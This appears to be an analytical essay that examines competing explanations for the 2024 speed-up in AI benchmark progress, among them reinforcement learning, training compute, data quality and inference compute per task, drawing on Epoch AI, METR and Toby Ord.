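WeirdML can serve as a rough control group because the models tested on it came from the same companies and years as those tested on other benchmarks. If a general improvement such as larger training runs had sped everything up in 2024, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. It did not, and Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. That would suggest that RL on particular kinds of task caused the speed-up elsewhere.

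WeirdML is only a partial control, because the same reasoning models were tested on it, with their RL training and ability to reason at length. A true control group would have had neither. At most, the comparison is between tasks that RL targeted heavily and tasks that it targeted less.

The shortage of early data is the more serious weakness. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and a slope measured over one year is very imprecise. If six record-setting models were spread evenly over that year and scattered by about 2 points around the trend, the standard error of the slope would be about 2.4 points a year, so a true baseline of 8 could easily be measured as 4 or 12. Spreading the same six models over two years would halve the error. A real doubling might go unnoticed when the baseline is this uncertain.

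If the speed-up began in early 2024, a baseline made from the year before September 2024 would include only a few months at the slower rate. A straight line on WeirdML is therefore some evidence against a general speed-up in September, but almost none against one in the spring.

### The forecast that the RL boost will fade

If RL did cause the speed-up, the fast pace might not last. Epoch AI's May 2025 essay argues that RL could grow quickly at first because it used so little computing power. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much computing power for reasoning as o1, and released it only four months later. Total training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so RL would have to slow to that rate once it took up a large share of the total.

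Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning models started with relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of what DeepSeek had used to train the underlying model, while the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that the field was at a "crossover point" where a little extra spending on RL brought large gains. Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026.

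The k·g calculation for compute gives the possible size of the slowdown. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it goes through three tenfold increases a year, compared with only 0.6 if it grows fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, RL's contribution falls by four fifths. If RL supplied all 7 of the extra points per year after the 2024 break, its contribution would drop to 1.4 points per year, and overall progress would slow from 15 points per year to a little over 9.

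At least one company seems to have reached the limit early. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it implied that it had spent as much computing power on RL as on the original training. Epoch AI thought the true share was lower, between that figure and the 10% it estimated for o3. In either case, companies had much less room for tenfold increases in RL computing power by the end of 2025, so progress in 2026 should have been slower.

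It was not. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the newer score in this table:

| On 12 September | Best ECI score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | |
| 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 13.4 |
| 2026 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 16 |

The frontier then moved further ahead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) report that it scored 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Epoch AI's September trend line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed how it estimates the index (Barry,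 *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026).

METR's time horizons cannot settle the question, because its tasks are too easy to measure the newest models well. One commentator on LessWrong thinks METR's 80% horizons grew rapidly up to o3 and then returned to their earlier slope at a higher level. This matches the argument's prediction exactly, but the commentator judged it by eye from a chart, and no similar pattern appears in the ECI.

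The forecast that progress would slow by 2026 has so far failed, but RL may still have contributed to the 2024 speed-up. Epoch AI acknowledged from the start that better data or methods might account for much of the gain from reasoning models, in which case slower growth in RL compute would matter less. Another driver may also have taken over as RL slowed.

OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models, before any RL, predict text they have not seen. According to thezvi's commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved markedly since GPT-5.3. The first GPT-5.3 model came out in February 2026, about when RL was due to slow. The figures cover only one company, OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement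 artefact.

The other candidate is AI assistance in research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and credited most of the increase to AI. If either driver replaced RL, the frontier could keep its pace while the boost from RL faded, and the trend in total scores would not show the change.

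### What arrived together

Timing is even less useful for separating the parts of the reasoning explanation. Epoch AI points out that companies made several related changes within a few months: they used more RL after the original training, their models began to write out long reasoning, and they used more inference compute, the computation a trained model uses on each task. The test's equation needs a separate switch S for each change. If all the switches turn on at the same model release, their columns of numbers are identical, and no amount of later data can separate their contributions to the jump or the slope change.

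The DeepSeek pair has the same limitation. R1 differs from V3 both in its additional training and in how much it writes before it answers, so the 6.6-point gain combines the effects of both. RL may also have made the longer reasoning useful, in which case part of the gain can't be assigned to either alone. To learn more, researchers have to vary how much computation a single trained model can spend on each answer.

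## Can training compute or training data explain the speed-up?

Faster growth in training compute very probably did not cause the 2024 speed-up. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and it would have had to grow about twentyfold a year to lift progress from 8 points a year to 15. Compute could still have contributed if each tenfold increase added more points after the break, which is plausible. Training data is harder to judge because nobody has published a measure of how quickly the companies' data was improving before 2024.

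### Compute growth around 2024

Training compute growth of 5 times a year is 0.7 tenfold increases a year, the quantity g in the earlier notation. Epoch AI gives it a 90% range of 4 to 6 times. Because this is a single rate for the periods before and after the break combined, it could be consistent with a modest change in 2024, but hardly with a rise to 20 times a year. Training costs have been rising about 3.5 times a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved about 50% a year. If compute had grown 20 times a year at the same rate of chip improvement, costs would have risen more than thirteenfold annually, and a training run that cost $100 million in spring 2024 would have been followed two years later by one costing about $18 billion.

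Growth in the supply of AI chips slowed, which counts against the compute explanation. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5 times a year from 2024. The slowdown didn't tightly constrain the leading companies, because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world total. Companies have also run their chips for longer, but Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that the duration of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which is far too slow to make up the difference.

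Evidence from individual models also gives little support to the compute explanation. GPT-5 held the ECI record in September 2025, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it used about a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5. GPT-5 probably also used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The essay, written in February 2026, also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

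Companies have not published training compute figures for the leading models of 2026, and Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. If the newest models used far more compute than the trend implies, compute may be helping to sustain the fast pace now. But that would not explain how the fast pace began, because Epoch AI found a rate of 15 points a year in data that ended in December 2025.

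### How fast compute would have had to grow

Suppose first that compute produced all of the earlier progress. Then 0.7 tenfold increases a year yielded 8 points, and each was worth 11.4 points. At the same return, 15 points a year takes 1.31 tenfold increases, or growth of about 20 times a year. The calculation fits on one line:

required growth = 5^(15/8) ≈ 20

The exponent is the slope ratio, which is uncertain. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range for that ratio, 1.3, compute would have to grow 8-fold a year, and at the top, 3.1, almost 150-fold. The milder acceleration in METR's time horizons, about 40%, would require 9.5-fold growth a year. Even the lowest of these rates is faster than the 4- to 6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI considers likely.

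For training compute to explain a rise from 8 to 15 points a year, it would have had to grow at least 20-fold a year. This is a minimum because better algorithms and data produced some of the earlier progress. Compute therefore produced less than 8 points a year, and each tenfold increase was worth less than 11.4 points, so supplying the extra 7 points would have taken more tenfold increases.

Researchers measure the combined effect of algorithms and data as software progress, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year. If compute grows 5-fold in a year and software progress makes it 3 times as effective, the combined gain is the same as from 15 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute growth accounts for 59% of that gain.

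| Software progress before the break | Compute's share of the 8 points | Points per tenfold increase | Compute growth needed for 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.4 | 20 times a year |
| 3 times a year | 59% | 6.8 | 53 times a year |
| 10 times a year | 41% | 4.7 | 150 times a year |

Epoch AI's essay collects estimates of software progress whose error ranges run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own best guess is about 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That guess includes recent gains from post-training (everything done to a model after its original training on text), so it is probably too high for the period before 2024. Several well-known estimates agree on about 3 or 4 times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because some of them measure the cost of training a model and another measures the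 cost of running one.

A different kind of evidence gives the middle row some support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms and data, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. The time horizon rose in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454. At that rate, increasing compute fivefold each year would slightly more than double the horizon annually, whereas METR's trend of one doubling every seven months amounts to 1.7 doublings a year. If these two families of fairly weak models are a guide to the frontier, compute supplied about three fifths of the long-run growth in horizons.

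### The value of a tenfold increase may have changed

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the return on compute stayed the same. The main reason to doubt this is that early reinforcement learning produced large gains from little compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year* stresses that the speed-up required almost no extra spending, since compute costs did not start rising faster than before, and concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed.

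In the middle row of the table, the return would have had to rise from 6.8 points per tenfold increase in compute to about 17. Reasoning training may explain some of that rise. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved performance on science and mathematics questions as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. At the old return, that is worth about 7 points, close to the 6.6 points that separate DeepSeek's R1 from the model it was built on. But a company gets this gain only once, while the speed-up added another 7 points every year. RL could account for that only if its returns stayed high as companies scaled it up. Epoch AI finds too little public information about post-training compute to estimate even how fast it has grown.

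If RL did raise the returns, much of the credit for the speed-up belongs to the training method.

Compute growth might also explain the speed-up after a delay. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth did. Faster compute growth could also take time to speed up progress, in which case the 2023 surge in chip sales would have affected frontier models later, partly through experiments that the figures for training runs leave out. This explanation is hard to refute at present. It is also somewhat too flexible, because a lag of uncertain length can connect almost any rise in compute with almost any speed-up. But it does predict that the slower growth in chip sales since 2024 should begin to slow capability gains by about 2027.

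### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

The division between compute and software also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by measuring "compute-equivalent gains". A new algorithm that needs a tenth of the compute to match the old one has a gain of 10.

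They started with a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and reversed its modern refinements one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested improvements together, including the move to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate one another.

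The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The gains from refinements made to transformers after 2017 barely grew with scale. The researchers extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which was their trend value for a notable model in 2023 but far below the largest training runs of that year. At that scale, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of training text (the "Chinchilla" rule) contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

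None of the study's models had more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Epoch AI calculates that an earlier version of the study extrapolated its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. I therefore trust the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale much more than the factor of 352.

 The direction of the effect has support from earlier work on speech recognition; the exact size has none at that scale.

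An algorithm of this kind can bend the trend while compute grows at its usual pace. Suppose that the old algorithm earns k points per tenfold increase in compute and the new one earns a larger number, k′. Once companies adopt the new algorithm, progress rises from k·g to k′·g points a year. The increase is

(k′ − k)·g

The speed-up disappears if the company stops using the algorithm, because k′ falls back to k, or if compute stops growing, because g becomes zero. No share of it can be assigned to compute alone, just as no share of a rectangle's area can be assigned to its width alone.

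Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two large innovations in the study, cannot have caused the 2024 speed-up this way. Companies adopted both well before the break, so the baseline already includes most of what they add each year. The method must have entered frontier models around 2024, and reasoning training is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI suggests that it would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 and became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Steady growth in compute may therefore have made models large enough for reasoning training to work well. A baseline test cannot rule this out, because the explanation does not require any change in compute growth.

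This account has difficulty explaining the year to February 2026, when capabilities kept rising although training compute grew little. When g is close to zero, (k′ − k)·g is also close to zero, even if the new algorithm's k′ is much larger than k. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation for that year.

Scale dependence also undermines the table of required growth. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, in which only part of the network works on each word. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. An estimate of software progress such as "3 times a year" therefore depends on which older model is used for comparison, and some of the progress attributed to software is due to growing compute.

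### What forecasts of slower compute growth assume

Whitfill and colleagues tie compute and algorithms together even more closely. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that efficiency improves only as companies spend more compute on experiments. In the long run this gives

growth of horizon = γ·(1 + r)·growth of compute

Here γ is the power of 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen comparison, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in experimental compute, which they estimate at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, they forecast a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029.

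The forecast assumes that research labour, human or artificial, does not limit progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. The result changed little when Whitfill and colleagues also let the number of human researchers affect progress, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

A more serious problem is the model's assumption that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If horizon growth sped up in 2024 and compute growth did not, the ratio between them changed, and the model does not explain why. Slower compute growth may still slow progress.

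### The jump of Claude Mythos Preview

The compute explanation fits better for a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and on the company's own index it represented about six months' progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which he takes as some evidence that it is about five times as large.

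Another outside guess puts its training compute at about 10²⁷ operations, which would be near the long-run trend. Growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4's training compute would reach 1.7 × 10²⁷ by April 2026, so a run of 10²⁷ would not have been exceptional for the field. Neither guess deserves much weight, because Anthropic has not disclosed the figure and a model's price depends on profit margins and chip scarcity as well as the model's size.

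The guesses are compatible, though. A fivefold increase is one ordinary year's growth in frontier compute. If Anthropic had kept its largest models at roughly the same size for a while and then took a year's growth in one step, that step would have returned it to the field's trend and put it above its own. At 6.8 points per tenfold increase, five times the compute adds 4.8 points, or nearly four months of progress at the post-2024 rate, and Mythos was about four months early. The inputs don't justify so close a match, since the other rows of the table give between two and a half and six and a half months. But it shows that one large run could have been enough.

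Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, provides a rough comparison. It landed on the company's earlier trend, which is what we would expect if Mythos's size caused its jump, but also if Anthropic had used some new technique only in Mythos. The jump may also appear only in Anthropic's index. Todd reports that outside attempts to convert the score to the public ECI put Mythos on the existing trend.

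A single large training run should cause only a one-time jump in capabilities, so it would not explain a lasting speed-up at Anthropic. The website Globaia reports that METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute for Anthropic.

### The case for data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that few new algorithms have had a massive effect in recent years. The main exceptions are RL on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", an extra stage between the original training and the final adjustments, and both depend heavily on the right data. Beren thinks other refinements matter far less than better data.

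Companies certainly changed their data. They moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily, added synthetic text written by other models, and bought material from human experts. They also commissioned tasks for RL. What the argument lacks is a date or a rate for any of these changes:

| Change | What outsiders can see | Pre-2024 series for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | Public collections released over the years | None |
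| Synthetic text | A few published comparisons | None |
| Expert-written data | Some suppliers' revenue, such as Surge AI's $1 billion or more | None |
| RL tasks | Reports of large spending by OpenAI and Anthropic | None |

Spending on training data is a poor substitute for the missing series. It shows that companies value data, but a company may pay more because good data has become scarcer or because the company has more money.

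Synthetic text also makes the effects of data and compute harder to separate. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs can reach a given score with very little compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. The compute that went into the larger model is usually not counted. If GPT-5 learned from text that other models had written, some of the compute it appeared to save was compute that OpenAI had used elsewhere.

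### Holding the model fixed and changing the data

Patel and Han (2026) ran the most direct experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

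With the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 per year. Newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 per year.

Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipe gives a factor of 44, but when Patel and Han changed both at once, efficiency improved 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Data's share of this joint gain depends on which change is counted first. If the new data is counted first, it contributes the full factor of 12, or about 92% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale. If the new recipe is counted first, data adds only a factor of 4, or 52%. So the experiment supports the claim that data mattered at least as much as recipes, but not a precise ratio of three to one.

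Gundlach and colleagues gave data a much smaller role, partly because they did not test it. They measured how well models predict text, which is hard to compare between models trained on different text, and took their figure for data from other studies. One of those studies found that most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of each other, but it reported a tenfold gain for its own new collection. Patel and Han's benchmark scores are better suited to the question, but models score higher on a benchmark when their training data resembles it. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText on questions written in ordinary English.

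Both experiments used models much smaller than frontier models. Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need so much text that strict filtering would force them to train on the same pages many times. They also point out that their measure misses another benefit of better recipes, which is that they kept very large training runs from breaking down.

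Their experiment is still the closest thing to a data series from before the speed-up, and it gives a rough idea of how much data would have had to improve to explain it. At 6.8 points per tenfold gain in efficiency, improving by a factor of 1.51 a year contributes 1.2 of the baseline's 8 points a year. For data to explain the whole speed-up, that yearly factor would have had to rise to about 16. Better filtering of web pages is very unlikely to have achieved that. Synthetic text, expert-written data and RL tasks might have contributed more, but Patel and Han didn't test them.

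The companies could run the missing test of whether training data explains the speed-up. They would need to train one fixed model separately on the text they used in each year since 2021, train copies of a second model on each year's RL tasks, and check whether the gains grew larger in 2024.

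## Did the gains come from spending more computing power per task?

Some of the gains came from spending more computing power per task, but how much depends on how one divides the credit between longer reasoning and reinforcement learning (RL). Recent models reason at length, which takes a lot of extra inference compute. By one count, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of an early reasoning model's gains on three benchmarks. Counting the two contributions in the opposite order could attribute most of the same gains to RL.

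The answer affects how long fast progress can last. A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If recent gains came mainly from spending more on each task, they should run out when AI becomes more expensive than the people it would replace.

### Comparing models at equal inference compute

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published by Toby Ord in October 2025, is the best-known attempt to separate the two contributions. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed it was built from. He plotted each model's benchmark scores against the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the reasoning model's scores at different lengths formed a nearly straight line. The older model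 was a single point slightly below that line.

Let B be the older model's score and R the reasoning model's. The older model writes x tokens, and the reasoning model can usefully write a larger number, X. Ord's split is then

total gain = [R(x) − B(x)] + [R(X) − R(x)]

Ord credits RL for the gain at equal inference compute, R(x) − B(x), and longer reasoning for the further gain, R(X) − R(x).

| Benchmark | Points from RL | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
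|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH level 5 required about 30 times as many tokens, and the 15-point gain on GPQA Diamond required more than 10 times as many. Ord concedes that a straight line fits poorly near 0% or 100%, which exaggerates the Mock AIME result. But when he used an S-shaped curve, he still found that RL contributed much less than longer reasoning.

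Epoch AI had studied the same two models two months earlier, using the data that Ord later reused, and split the credit roughly evenly between reasoning training and extra computing power per task. It credited reasoning training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with its "extended thinking" switched off. But even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor.

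This accounts for a good part of the disagreement. Ord's line for MATH level 5 rises 28 points for 30 times the tokens, or 5.7 points per doubling. If the model wrote twice as much with extended thinking off, it would gain 5.7 points from the extra length and 6 from RL. Crediting all 11.7 points to training raises training's share of the total gain from 18% to 34%. The two analyses also use different units, because Epoch AI converted scores into the training compute needed to produce them. Ord's correction seems right, since the extra tokens cost money whether or not Anthropic labels them as thinking.

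A bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, at the very start of reasoning training. Ord would like to compare successive reasoning models too, but outsiders can't separate the effect of more RL from everything else that changed between releases. If Anthropic also made other improvements to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of the gain at equal length came from those improvements, and RL contributed even less than Ord estimates.

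### Counting in the other order

Ord's equation adds RL first and the extra tokens second. One could equally give the extra tokens to the older model and then add RL:

total gain = [B(X) − B(x)] + [R(X) − B(X)]

Separating the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of extra tokens requires the older model's score with 30 times as many tokens, which Ord's charts do not include. A model that has not learned to reason at length may gain almost nothing from the extra tokens. If the older model's score stayed the same, reinforcement learning would account for the entire 34-point gain on MATH level 5.

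The older model could probably make some use of the extra compute by answering each question many times and taking the most common answer. A review of capability measures by METR (2026) cites evidence that such voting improves scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, but also cites work that found the gains level off after several hundred attempts. If voting added, say, 8 points, RL would account for the remaining 26, or 76% of the total, compared with 18% by Ord's count. As with data and training recipes, the split depends on which change is counted first, because most of the gain requires RL and longer reasoning together.

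Newer models show the same dependence. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They kept the prompts and software the same and allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual limits. The newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A comparison at a small budget would have missed much of that progress. Ord measures the RL gain at the older model's short length, where it is likely to be smallest.

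Older models could not achieve some gains at any budget that researchers tried. METR (2026) had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers re-measured their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements and were more cost-effective than people up to a budget of at most $3,000, after which people did better. More spending helped only after training had produced a model that could use it, and even then the returns fell quickly.

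### How far RL scales

Ord (2025) also argues, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, that improving a model through RL takes a lot of compute once the early gains are over. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL line is about half as steep, Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

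The estimate is rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so Ord had to infer the hundredfold ranges from the spacing. Taken literally, a rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies a factor of about 4,000. A later OpenAI chart shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and o3, which gives a figure closer to Ord's.

Early RL was still good value because it used so little compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises a company's total training bill from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of the original training. If this improves the model as much as tripling the tokens per answer would, a company with many users saves a great deal. Once RL costs as much as the original training, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole bill by 5.5, so Ord expects further gains from computing power to come mostly from inference.

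Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It questions Ord's factor of 10,000, because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little, and a better algorithm can make performance rise much faster with compute. In one smaller-scale study, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as DeepSeek's GRPO. Ord's figure is therefore a reasonable description of RL at OpenAI around the time of o1 and o3, but a weak basis for forecasting 2026 and later.

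### Longer tasks cost more for people too

Even if every new model uses more tokens per task, higher spending may not drive progress. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a person also charges more for a day's work than for an hour's. If a model goes from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks and its bill rises eightfold, it still costs the same fraction of what a person would charge for the task. Redwood Research would count only a rise in that fraction as inference scaling.

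An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a human expert costs $120 an hour. An old model can do one-hour tasks for $6, or 5% of the human cost, and barely improves with a larger budget. The table gives the longest task that the old model and two possible successors can each complete half the time.

| Budget per task | Old model | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
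| $12 | 1.2 hours | 2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| $24 | 1.3 hours | 4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| $48 | 1.3 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of human cost at $48 | 31% | 5% | 20% |

Both successors make it worthwhile to spend $48 instead of $6. A can do larger tasks at the same cost per hour of human work. If that pattern continued, a later model could do 64-hour tasks for $384, still 5% of what a person would charge. B improves only a little, and its cost per hour of human work rises. If costs kept rising at the same rate, doubling the horizon again would bring the cost to $384 for a four-hour task, or 80% of the human cost, and the doubling after that would cost more than three times as much as a person.

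Ord's method cannot distinguish A from B. At $6, all three models can complete one-hour tasks, so comparing them at equal compute attributes the entire gain to inference in both cases. That is correct in the sense that a $6 limit would have prevented the gain, but only B is on a trend that cannot continue for long.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 looked like A, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more inference relative to human cost. Its curves are also invented, so they clarify the question but aren't evidence for an answer. Comparing an AI's cost with a human's also works best for well-defined tasks. On a vague assignment, an agent may spend much of its budget on approaches that an experienced employee would immediately rule out, and its cost could then grow faster than the human's.

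### Did costs rise faster than horizons?

Redwood Research's distinction leads to a pre-period test. Let C be the cost of a task at the model's time horizon, h the length of that horizon in human hours, and w the hourly human wage. The quantity to track is

cost share = C / (w·h)

If wages are steady, the cost share rises only if C doubles faster than h. A reader of Redwood Research's post proposed comparing their doubling times. But a rising share can explain a speed-up only if it rose faster after reasoning models arrived than before.

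To explain the acceleration, inference cost would have to rise considerably as a share of human cost. Epoch AI's 40% acceleration in METR's horizons amounts to about 0.7 extra doublings a year. Redwood Research gives an example in which, on tasks with easily checked answers, eight times the inference compute doubles the horizon. If all the extra doublings came from inference at that rate, the share would grow about 2.6-fold a year, rising from 5% to 100% in about three years. METR's faster estimate, a doubling every 89 days, would require the share to grow about 27-fold a year, reaching 100% in 11 months. Extra inference could therefore have produced a mild speed-up for some time, but a strong one only briefly, unless the share started far below 5%.

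In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for a rise in costs using a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. He divided cost by task length to get the price of having a model do an hour's worth of human work, then compared it with about $120 an hour for a software engineer.

| Model | Point on the chart | Cost per human hour | Share of human cost |
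|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cheapest rate | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Cheapest rate | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Where gains level off | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | Cheapest rate | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 292% |

Each model cost much more per hour as it approached its limit, and models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending accounts for part of METR's trend.

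The figures support the pattern within each model better than they support a trend over time. Ord did not plot costs against release dates, though he would like to see this done. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model without long reasoning, and Grok 4, a reasoning model from July 2025, have the same cheapest rate. OpenAI's models have the highest costs, but METR was apparently still estimating their prices from those of o1, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. The differences between companies are therefore large enough to hide a change over time or to look like one.

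In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said his team typically allowed recent models about 8 million tokens per task. He estimated that on the longer tasks this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person. He did not have precise figures, and discounts for text that a model has already processed make the exact cost hard to calculate. He expected very long tasks to become expensive eventually.

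METR's total spending on each model doesn't show how much spending its result required. Researchers there keep running a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes well beyond that point, so the bill may be many times what was needed. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) instead multiplied each model's posted price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks and adjusted for quality. The resulting index rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025, but the range ran from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. The study had token counts only from July and August 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. Its series also begins seven months after the first reasoning model, so it has no data from the period before reasoning models.

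Inference compute per task was not a new driver of progress. Ord estimates that since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. The test needs separate figures for the years before and after reasoning models, which he does not give. The available cost data are compatible with a jump in cost share when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, but they do not establish a lasting rise across the field.

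### How long high costs last

A new capability may also be expensive only at first. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, models reason more concisely, and chips and software improve. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

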